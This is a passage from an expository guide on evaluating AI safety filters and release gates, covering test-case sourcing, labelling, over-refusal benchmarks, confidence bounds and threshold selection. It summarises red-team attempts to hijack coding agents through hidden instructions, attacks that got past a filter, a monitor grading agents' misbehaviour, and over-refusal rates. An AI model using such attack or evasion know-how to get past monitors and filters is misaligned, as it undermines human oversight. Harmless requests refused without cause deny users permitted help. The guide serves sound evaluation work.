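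| Deliberate attacks | skilled and persistent users | ordinary, careless violations |
| Sampled traffic | common, legitimate use | rare and grave violations |

Past failures make useful tests, but they bias comparisons between two systems. If testers collect the cases the old system got wrong, the new one will probably look better even if it makes just as many mistakes, because its mistakes will be on other cases. A fair comparison needs some cases that testers chose without looking at either system's results.

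Experts can write cases that nobody has yet seen in live use, but they write slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Policy experts described a user's character, aims and tactics, and another model then played that user in conversation. For covert influence campaigns, 16 descriptions produced 160 conversations. But those conversations are based on only 16 ideas, and they miss any tactic the experts didn't think of.

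Synthetic cases are cheap and avoid exposing private data, which is why Beno used them to test rules for coding agents. Beno found in an earlier round that the cases still looked like test material and made them more realistic, but they remained shorter than the real agent sessions on which Beno had modelled their length. This can matter because a test set without long actions would not reveal the effect of truncation. When Beno cut 20 very long actions to their first 16 kilobytes, 19 of 21 models detected fewer hazards, by between 9 and 39 percentage points.

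A model that generates or translates test cases may also refuse to write the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports losing harmful examples this way during translation of the data used to build its filter. The loss was greatest in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where harmful examples made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data, respectively, compared with 45.4% in English. The filter blocked more legitimate requests in those languages, which the paper attributes to the thinner coverage. Refusals would reduce the number of harmful cases in a test set in the same way.

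Attack tests go out of date as attackers change their methods, and some are too similar to the training data from the start. OpenAI drew its hidden-instruction tests for GPT-5.4 from the same collections as the training examples, and warned that the scores do not show how the model would handle new attacks. A later section describes tests against persistent attackers.

Real examples are scarcest for the most serious violations, because few people attempt them and those who do have reason to hide them. The law may forbid testers to keep some of the material, such as images of child abuse, and a realistic request for help with a biological weapon can itself contain dangerous information. OpenAI had few real examples when it tested a monitor that grades misbehaviour by its own coding agents from 0 to 4 in severity. Staff had labelled only 21 real records as level 3. The monitor judged each record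 ten times and gave a grade of 3 or higher in 205 of 210 verdicts (97.6%). Repeating the judgment shows how consistent the monitor is, but the test still covers only 21 events. On 63 borderline records, the monitor recognised 69%.

When a category has few real cases, testers have to rely on cases from experts and attackers, and on synthetic cases. They should report the results for each source separately, so that the results on 1,000 synthetic cases don't hide the results on 20 real ones.

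### Label the cases

Labellers decide whether each test case is violating or legitimate, and they need a written rulebook that settles doubtful points. Two labellers judge each case without seeing each other's answer. When they disagree, a third person or the policy's owner decides, a step known as adjudication.

Beno used AI models for the first two steps. GPT-6 wrote and labelled the cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them under the rulebook without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels, but this figure is inflated because each case has a separate label for each of 28 rules, and most labels are "no". They agreed on every label in 96.6% of cases and disagreed on at least one label in the remaining 90 or so.

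Two labellers can also agree and both be wrong, which is a particular risk when both are AI models trained on similar text. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 300 answers that GPT-5.2 had graded as safe or unsafe, and agreed with 93.2% and 96.6% of its grades. That is good enough to find large differences between systems, but not to confirm a false-allow rate below 1%, because the disputed labels outnumber the errors being measured. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges gave similar results when identifying harmless requests that a model had refused, but much less similar results when identifying harmful answers. If people can check only some of the labels, they should start with the harmful answers.

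Disagreement can also mean that the policy is unclear. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) used a published French test set with legitimate posts that resemble hate speech, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it. Native-speaking annotators had labelled 55% of these supposedly harmless posts as hateful. A system that blocks such a post may be applying the policy much as a French reader would, so the policy's owner has to decide whether the policy prohibits the post before anyone counts the block as an error.

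The GPT-5.5 card reports an error in one of its tests. The model scored 86.8% on hate, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policies permit such translations, but the test had counted them as violations. A gate with a 90% minimum would have rejected the model for doing what the policy allows. OpenAI investigated because the score was bad. Testers have less reason to investigate mistakes that make a system look good, so they should recheck a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

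### Cases that the evidence cannot decide

Some cases have no right answer from the available evidence. Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". If an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, it may be part of an attempt at sexual abuse, but if an older sibling sends it, it may be about a surprise present. A system given only the message has to treat both the same way.

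Better training cannot fix errors caused by missing information. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separated these errors from those caused by a poor decision rule. They studied a controller that decides whether an AI model should help, refuse or ask a question, using only the policy text and two yes-or-no signals from inside the model. In one pair of cases, a request for help with a meeting and a request for forged documents produced identical signals. Li and Shen calculated that even the best possible rule using those signals would do worse than the best rule with full information. Only changing the controller's inputs could close that gap.

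The best label for such a case is "unknown". Beno used it for seven listed kinds of missing evidence. For example, a command to send code to another server may not show whether the server belongs to the user's project. Beno also prepared a version of each case with trusted facts about the project, which could settle some of these questions. In the main test, 1.5% of labels were unknown or excluded for other reasons, and Beno left them out of the error rates.

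It is reasonable to leave out cases where nobody can say which decision would be an error. But the live system must still decide them, so a test report should state how common they are and what the system did with them. If they are common, the system needs more evidence or should refer them to a person who can obtain it.

### Keep one set sealed

Developers tune rules and thresholds on the cases they can see, so the gate needs a sealed test set that nobody uses during development. Beno wrote cases in 106 families, each based on one scenario, such as cleaning up a code repository, and assigned whole families to either development or the final test. Dividing the cases at random would have put near-copies of the test cases in the development set.

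Before running any model, Beno sealed the 44 test families by recording a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The AI agent that ran the project never opened them. A hash shows only that the cases stayed the same, so the organisation also has to restrict who can read them. A sealed set also becomes less useful with each failed test. Sabadin and colleagues recommend replacing cases on a schedule because the vocabulary of harm changes quickly.

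### Tests of over-refusal, from XSTest to 2026

Researchers built public tests for false blocks after noticing that safety training made AI models refuse harmless questions. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) collects harmless prompts that look like dangerous instructions.

Both tests remain in use. Al Hasan and Biswas ran OR-Bench on their 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to bad ones (*r* = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and answering 0.16% of bad ones harmfully. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still answered 11.7% of bad ones harmfully. These models were already old when the study appeared in 2026, but the finding is a good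 reason never to infer one error rate from the other.

Scores from these tests also depend on how testers count partial answers. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses XSTest and a newer test, FalseReject. It counts a safe partial answer as a success on FalseReject, but a partial refusal as an error on XSTest. It also combines both kinds of error on XSTest into one rate, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind (250 safe and 200 unsafe). Because there are more safe prompts, a model that refused everything would be wrong 56% of the time, while one that helped with everything would be wrong 44% of the time.

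AI companies now publish results from larger private tests. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports how often Anthropic's 2025 models wrongly refused harmless requests: 0.13% of the time for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where a gate matters most. The model already scored 99.78% on harmful requests, which left little room to measure progress. Anthropic (2026) added harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

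Anthropic's September 2026 results cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, with separate sets of harmful and harmless requests. The table gives error rates for the model alone and for the model in the Claude app, where it also receives Anthropic's standing instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests, model alone | Harmful requests, app | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, app |
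|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the instructions reduced harmful answers by a factor of about eleven and raised wrong refusals from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic graded answers to harmful requests strictly. Many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included practical detail, such as advice on safer injection.

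A refusal rate of 0% suggests that the harmless requests have become too easy, and these tests also left out the extra classifiers that Anthropic runs in live use. Fable 5.1 refused fewer of the harmless test requests than Opus 5 did. But when Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic and picked out purely defensive work, Fable 5.1 blocked more of it than Opus 5, though less than Fable 5. A gate should therefore test the whole system that users will meet, including every filter around the model. A new version also needs its own test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November.

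### Results by language and group

Pooled rates hide differences between groups of users as well as between categories. In an October 2026 study, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless posts that resemble hateful ones and hateful posts without slurs or other obvious words, all written or checked by native-speaking experts. The table gives results for two of the systems.

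| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless posts flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful posts missed | PolyGuard: harmless posts flagged | PolyGuard: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both systems flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hateful ones. Anyone who looked only at false blocks would conclude that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. Moving the threshold would not help much, because in Arabic and Hindi both systems had only a 54% to 59% chance of scoring a hateful post higher than a harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

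These error rates are for hard cases, and both systems were designed to judge requests to AI models, not social media posts. Sabadin and Harding also work for a company that sells safety software. Even so, the differences between languages are too large to ignore, especially since PolyGuard's training data included Arabic and Hindi.

Testers can't predict which language will be worst. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of commercial AI models with harmful prompts in ten languages, and 22 of them gave harmful answers most often in English. The Grok models' rate of harmful answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Native speakers found badly mistranslated prompts behind some of the most unusual results. Translation quality explained little of the overall pattern, but in a small test set a few such errors could decide whether a language passes.

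Differences between groups appear within a single language too. Sap and colleagues (2019), cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When annotators learned which dialect a tweet was probably in, they called fewer tweets offensive, so part of the problem was in the labels. A test set with such labels would count some false blocks as correct.

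If one group appears more often in hostile prompts, a model will refuse more prompts about that group even if it treats all groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by comparing groups as if each had the same share of hostile prompts, which changed some refusal rates by up to 2.16 percentage points. But large differences remained on harmless prompts alone. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.5% of those mentioning Latinos.

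Small test sets can also show differences between languages that don't exist. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. Detecting one language that is really 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per language for each type of error, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

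## Calculate the rates and their uncertainty

A test set is only a sample of the cases a system will face, so a poor system can do well on it by luck. A system that wrongly allows 5% of violating cases has about an 8% chance of making no errors on a test of 50 such cases. Its observed false-allow rate would then be zero, and anyone who compared that figure with a 1% limit would approve the system even though its true rate is five times the limit.

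### Assume that the system is not good enough

A release gate is a statistical test. It should start by assuming that the system's error rate is at or above the limit, and the developer has to produce results that would be unlikely if that were true. Testers calculate the upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. The category passes only if this bound, and not just the observed rate, is below the limit. At 95% confidence, a system whose true rate equals the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of passing systems that are good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad systems people submit.

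*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, follows this rule. It recorded no false admissions among 20 test components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. This result passed the 20% limit set beforehand, but would have failed a 10% limit.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) applies the same principle to payments. Analysts review every payment by default, and the system may automatically approve or block payments in a score range only when the upper bound on its errors in that range is within the limit.

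Some testing software, such as *CIGate*, starts from the opposite assumption. *CIGate* compares each new version of an AI product with the previous one and blocks it only when there is enough evidence that quality has fallen by more than a set tolerance, which is two percentage points in the example settings. In a demonstration with 60 test cases, the score for refusals fell from 93.2% to 76.5%, and the program still marked it "ok". This can be a reasonable way to catch sudden deterioration without constantly interrupting developers. As a release gate, it would reward small tests, because using fewer cases would make a version less likely to fail.

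### The zero-failure rule

The simplest bound applies when a system makes no mistakes. Suppose that its true false-allow rate is *p* and that testers draw *n* independent violating cases from the kind it will face. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms of the first line gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

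*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no misses in 300 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors use it to estimate the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in reliability engineering, where a cautious decision cannot rest on an estimate of zero for a failure nobody has seen.

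If the system misses *k* cases, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer misses falls to 5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which a spreadsheet calculates as BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*). The table shows how many violating cases a test needs for the bound to meet each limit.

| Limit on the false-allow rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
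| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The 299-case test needs the fewest cases to show a rate of at most 1%, but it rejects many good systems. The next table gives the chance of passing each of the three tests for a 1% limit.

| Test | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 cases, no misses allowed | 74% | 22% | 5% |
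| 473 cases, at most one miss | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 cases, at most two misses | 97% | 39% | 5% |

A system whose true rate is one tenth of the limit still fails the smallest test about a quarter of the time. Developers who expect a rate not far below the limit should therefore plan a larger test from the start.

The 95% confidence level is a convention, and a dangerous category may need a higher one. A system with an error rate of 0.5% is about 4.5 times as likely to get through 299 cases without an error as a system with a rate of 1%, so that result is fairly weak evidence for the better system. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially finds the two rates equally likely. That regulator would need a result that is 100 times as likely from the better system, which takes 915 cases without an error.

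### What a limit of 0.01% would demand

For a high-risk category, an organisation might want to allow no more than one violating case in 10,000. Showing this takes 29,956 independent violating cases with no misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, testers would have to search about 30 million random cases to find that many. If experts wrote the cases instead and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 5,000 hours. The grading would also have to be nearly perfect, because a grader that wrongly reported a miss in 0.1% of cases would produce about 30 apparent misses from a flawless system.

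Smaller tests provide little information about rates this low. A system that allowed one violating case in 1,000, ten times the limit, would have a 59% chance of allowing none in a test of 520 violating prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench. Kaur concludes that when a harm is rare enough, no set of fixed prompts of practical size can establish safety, and that developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger sets. Repeated attempts by skilled attackers can distinguish good systems from bad ones with far fewer trials, provided that the attackers usually succeed against bad systems and fail against good ones.

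Combining two filters does not avoid the problem. If each misses 1% of violating cases, multiplying the rates gives 0.01%, but this is correct only if the misses are independent. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, if nobody has tested that assumption, the share of cases that both filters miss could be anywhere from zero to 1%. A disguised attack that gets past one filter may well get past the other. Testers can measure the pair as a single system, but showing a joint rate of 0.01% still takes 29,956 violating cases with no joint misses.

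### Nine misses in 52 cases

A small sample gives a wide confidence interval even when it includes some misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a filter for its coding agent missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, which corresponds to nine misses. The exact 95% interval is 8% to 30%, so the true miss rate on such actions could be half the reported rate or nearly double it.

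A gate uses only the upper end of the range. With the full 5% error allowance on that side, the upper bound is 28%, so the filter would fail a 20% limit even though its observed rate is 17%. If the observed rate stayed at 17%, it would take more than 500 cases to confirm that the true rate is below 20%.

The same filter's false-block rate is known much more precisely. The filter blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40, which gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% if the actions are independent. Anthropic explains that the set of dangerous actions is small because an agent has to attempt each one in a real session and somebody has to record and label it.

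Many reports calculate intervals from the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For nine misses in 52, the normal approximation gives 7% to 28%, which is close to the exact interval. With no misses, it gives 0% to 0% however few cases were tested, so the system would pass any limit. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that these intervals were too narrow. With 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, but for a limit on dangerous errors, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

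### Count groups when cases are related

All these formulas treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. Cases that share a scenario or template provide less evidence, because a system that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents with instructions hidden in the material the agents read. None of its 720 attempts, made up of 72 scenarios run ten times each, succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 3/720, or 0.4%, if every attempt counts separately, and 3/72, or 4.2%, if only scenarios count. Repeating a scenario reveals whether the model sometimes fails on it, but provides little evidence about other scenarios. A claim about new attacks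 of the same kind should therefore use the 4.2% bound.

Kaur gives a formula for cases between these extremes. If each group has *m* cases and the correlation within groups is *ρ*, the test is worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent cases. For the 720 attempts, a correlation of 0.1 would leave the equivalent of about 380, and a correlation of 1 would leave 72. This is an approximation, so Kaur advises against putting its result into the exact formula. The same reasoning applies to attackers who adapt. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different person or no memory of the first.

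The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. Beno drew 44 times at random from the 44 sealed families of coding-agent cases, allowing repeats, and calculated the error rate on all the cases in the families drawn. He repeated this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the interval. This gave the range of 13 to 41 percentage points mentioned earlier for the fall in interruptions of harmless actions. Treating the 252 actions as unrelated would have given a range of about 20 to 32 points, less than half as wide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar difference on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where correcting for the groups tripled the standard error.

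Resampling fails when there are no misses, because every resample also has none. In that case, it is safest to apply the zero-failure rule to the number of groups. Resampling is also unreliable when there are only a few groups, and collecting more cases from the same groups helps little.

### Many categories and repeated tests

At 95% confidence, each inadequate category has up to a 5% chance of passing. If ten categories are exactly at their limits, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

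The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error allowance among the categories. With ten categories and an even split, each gets 0.5% instead of 5%. The number of clean cases needed for a 1% limit becomes

ln 0.005 ÷ ln 0.99 = 527.2

which rounds up to 528 instead of 299. The organisation can then be 95% confident that it has not wrongly approved any category. The split need not be even, but the organisation has to fix it before the test. Giving a larger share to a category with few test cases makes that category easier to pass, which is a poor choice if the cases are scarce because the category is dangerous.

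Testers don't need this correction when a single approval requires passing every test. If a category has limits on both false allows and false blocks, testers can use 95% confidence for each. A system that breaks either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and it must also pass the other test to be approved.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a wrong approval. A system exactly at its limit that takes five independent tests has a 23% chance of passing at least one. Adding cases after a miss has a similar effect. Suppose a developer plans 299 cases, extends the test to 473 after one miss, and extends it again to 628 after two. Each stage is valid alone, but together they give a system at the 1% limit a 9.3% chance of passing. Stopping early because a system can no longer pass does not raise the chance of a wrong approval. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for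 certifying automated control systems, recommends adding test runs only while certification is still feasible.

An organisation that expects to test several times can divide the allowance among the attempts. Deng uses a series that always leaves some for later attempts, giving attempt *t* a share of 6/(π²*t*²). The first attempt gets 61% of the allowance, the second 15% and the third 7%. For a 1% limit, these attempts would need 348, 486 and 567 clean cases respectively.

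Dividing the allowance among attempts works only if each attempt uses a new sealed set. If a developer fixes the three cases that a system missed and runs the same set again, a clean result shows only that the fixes worked on those three cases. Beno reran the models on 16 families already used in an earlier test, and therefore labelled the new results exploratory.

Choosing the threshold on the test cases makes the result too favourable for the same reason. In Messoudi and Mansar's experiment, described earlier, a threshold chosen this way broke its limit on new cases about half the time. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its coding filter on the same 52 dangerous actions it used to report performance, so that stage's reported miss rate of 6.6% is probably too low for new actions. The figure also doesn't match any whole number of misses in 52, perhaps because it averages several runs, so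 Anthropic should have reported the counts.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set and measure the error rates on another. Anthropic did this in part when Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked a later version of the filter. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the filter, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The filter caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure combines the unseen attacks with the shared ones, so a gate should use only the result on the unseen attacks.

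### Correct for the grader's mistakes

A payment filter either allows or blocks each payment, so testers can count its misses directly. When an AI model answers a violating request, the answer must be checked for forbidden help. Developers often use another AI model to classify the answers, and its errors change the measured rate.

Two figures describe a grader. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real misses that it reports as misses. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of acceptable answers that it reports as acceptable. If the true false-allow rate is *m*, the grader reports a rate of

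*r* = *sm* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)

The first term is the real misses that it recognises and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *m* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI graders:

*m* = (*r* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose that a system wrongly answers 10 of 1,000 violating requests, so its true rate is 1%, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The grader will report about nine of the ten real misses, plus 2% of the 990 acceptable answers, or about 20. The measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. Applying the correction to the unrounded rate gives

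(0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 ÷ 0.88 = 1%

When real misses are rare, the grader's false alarms easily outnumber them, so the raw score overstates the miss rate. When misses are common, the raw score understates the rate because the misses the grader overlooks outnumber its false alarms. For this grader, the change comes at a true miss rate of about 17%. Comparing raw scores can therefore understate the difference between a good system and a bad one.

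Testers estimate *s* and *c* from answers that people have also labelled, so the interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes it. Suppose people labelled 200 real misses and 200 acceptable answers to measure the grader in the example. With 29 reported misses in 1,000 cases, the formula gives a 95% interval from zero to 3.3%. Even with unlimited test cases, the upper end would fall only to about 2.8%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the grader's false alarms.

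More human labels would help, particularly labels of acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small number of labels of each kind, such as ten, and then adding labels of whichever kind narrows the interval more. When misses are rare, people can more simply check every answer that the grader reports as a miss. In the example, this means reading 29 answers, and it removes the false alarms. Testers would still have to estimate how many misses the grader overlooked.

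The correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels of one kind for a collection of films, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of AI judges, 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100%, and for 28 of them the entire confidence interval was above 100%. Cutting such figures off at zero or 100% would hide the problem. An interval entirely outside the possible range suggests that the grader made different kinds of mistakes on the test than on the human-labelled answers.

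*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, measures how well the grader tells the two kinds of answer apart. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other estimates. Fiedler also found that its value can depend on which model wrote the answers. For one AI judge, it was 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Using *s* and *c* measured on one model's answers to correct another's results could make the better model appear worse with high confidence.

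Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates for each kind stay the same. Fiedler's results are a reason to check those error rates for every new version of a system, because the new version may fail in ways that the grader is less likely to detect. Fiedler's simulations favoured a different method, which was more stable when the grader was weak. It starts with the error rate that people found on a small sample of the system's own answers and adjusts it using the grader's results on the full test. If the grader is hardly better than guessing, people should grade the answers themselves. *CIGate* does not apply its gate when the grader is no better than chance.

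A test report should therefore include the raw counts, the number of independent groups, the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the number of human labels used to estimate each, and the corrected rate with its interval. Few developers publish all of this. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on advanced AI models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

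### Choose a threshold with a guarantee

Testers can use the same cases to choose a threshold and to test it if the method of choosing accounts for the search over thresholds. Several such methods work with any model, and their guarantees hold for a finite number of cases.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each candidate threshold separately. The test assumes that the threshold's error rate exceeds the limit, and the threshold is kept only if the data make this implausible. The developer can divide the error allowance among all the candidates, as with categories, or use fixed-sequence testing, which kept its limit most reliably in Messoudi and Mansar's experiment. Fixed-sequence testing tests each threshold at the full 5%, usually starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure. With 95% confidence, every threshold it accepts is within the limit.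 *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes an earlier method with a similar guarantee. It chooses the most permissive threshold for which the upper confidence bound is below the limit both there and at every stricter threshold.

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies a simple condition. For a false-allow limit of *α* and *n* violating cases, the condition is

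(misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Adding 1 counts the next case as a miss. With 299 cases and a limit of 1%, the method allows up to two misses, while the zero-failure rule allows none. If there are no misses, 99 cases are enough for the method.

The method needs fewer cases because it controls only the average. If many organisations each chose a threshold this way, their average false-allow rate would be at most 1%, but with 299 cases and a score that rarely gives ties, about 42% of them would exceed 1%. The original paper shows the same variation in software that marks growths on medical images. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 images for choosing the threshold, the average miss rate over 1,000 repetitions was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many repetitions must have exceeded the limit.

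| Method | What it guarantees | Misses allowed in 299 cases at a 1% limit | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound at a threshold fixed beforehand | At most a 5% chance of approving a rate above the limit | 0 | Independent cases that represent future ones |
| Learn then Test, in a fixed order | At most a 5% chance that any accepted threshold is above the limit | 0 | The same, and an order chosen without looking at the data |
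| Conformal risk control | Average rate within the limit | 2 | Exchangeable cases, and errors that never increase as the threshold gets stricter |

An average is acceptable for frequent, reversible errors, such as putting too many harmless emails in a spam folder. An organisation that releases one system for a high-risk category cannot average its result with those of other organisations, so it should use a method that controls the chance of a wrong approval.

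The choice of denominator also affects which method is suitable. Making the system stricter cannot increase the share of violating cases that it allows, so conformal risk control suits the false-allow rate. The share of allowed cases that are violating can rise or fall, because a stricter threshold also removes legitimate cases from the denominator. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly for such measures and offers an extension. Learn then Test works for them without modification. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for invented statements, where it adjusts one setting, and Learn then Test for omissions, where it adjusts two together.

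A guarantee for all cases together can hide a failure in one category, just as a pooled error rate can. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a single threshold can keep errors well within the limit for the majority of cases while letting them exceed it for a minority. Each category therefore needs its own calculation and its own share of the error allowance.

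All these methods assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. Conformal risk control needs the test and future cases to be exchangeable, which means that any order of them is equally likely. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that all the cases are independent draws from the same source. Old fraud cases break both assumptions if criminals have since changed their methods, and a later section covers how to keep checking a system as conditions change. Expert-written attacks also break them if real attackers use different ones. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking the test to live use, even a perfect test result places no upper limit on the live error rate. For categories with determined attackers, the calculated bound therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test.

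## Assign each category to the machine, to people or out of scope

Testing produces an upper confidence bound on each category's false-allow rate and another on its false-block rate. The machine may allow content in a category if the false-allow bound is within its limit, and may block content if the false-block bound is within its limit, so it can have one permission without the other.

The procedure for each category has five steps:

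1. Check whether the law requires a person to take part in the decision. Good test results do not remove that duty.
2. Compare the upper bound on the false-allow rate with its limit. If the bound is within the limit, the machine may allow cases without review.
3. Compare the upper bound on the false-block rate with its limit. If the bound is within the limit, the machine may block cases without review.
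4. Send all other decisions to people, provided that they are competent to judge the category and have time for the expected number of cases.
5. Put the category out of scope if neither the machine nor the reviewers can handle it.

When violations are rare, permission to allow saves far more work than permission to block. If the machine may only block, people still have to review everything else, which is nearly all the traffic. Either permission covers only the version that testers measured, and it should have an expiry date.

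### Four categories, four outcomes

Suppose that a discussion platform checks posts before they appear and that its staff can review 2,000 posts a day. In every category, it tolerates a false-allow rate of at most 2% and a false-block rate of at most 1%, both at 95% confidence. The test results are:

| Category | Violating posts allowed | Upper bound (limit 2%) | Legitimate posts blocked | Upper bound (limit 1%) | Outcome |
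|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 of 600 | 1.3% | 4 of 2,000 | 0.5% | machine allows and blocks |
| Fraud | 4 of 150 | 6.0% | 30 of 2,000 | 2.0% | people decide |
| Weapons | 0 of 40 | 7.2% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.6% | out of scope |
| Medical advice | 1 of 500 | 0.9% | 160 of 2,000 | 9.1% | machine allows, people check blocks |

Spam passes both tests, but fraud fails both, so people review all 1,000 fraud posts a day. The observed false-allow rate for fraud, 2.7%, is already over the limit, and a larger test will help only if the true rate is below the limit. That is possible, because a system with a true rate of exactly 2% would miss four or more of 150 cases about 35% of the time.

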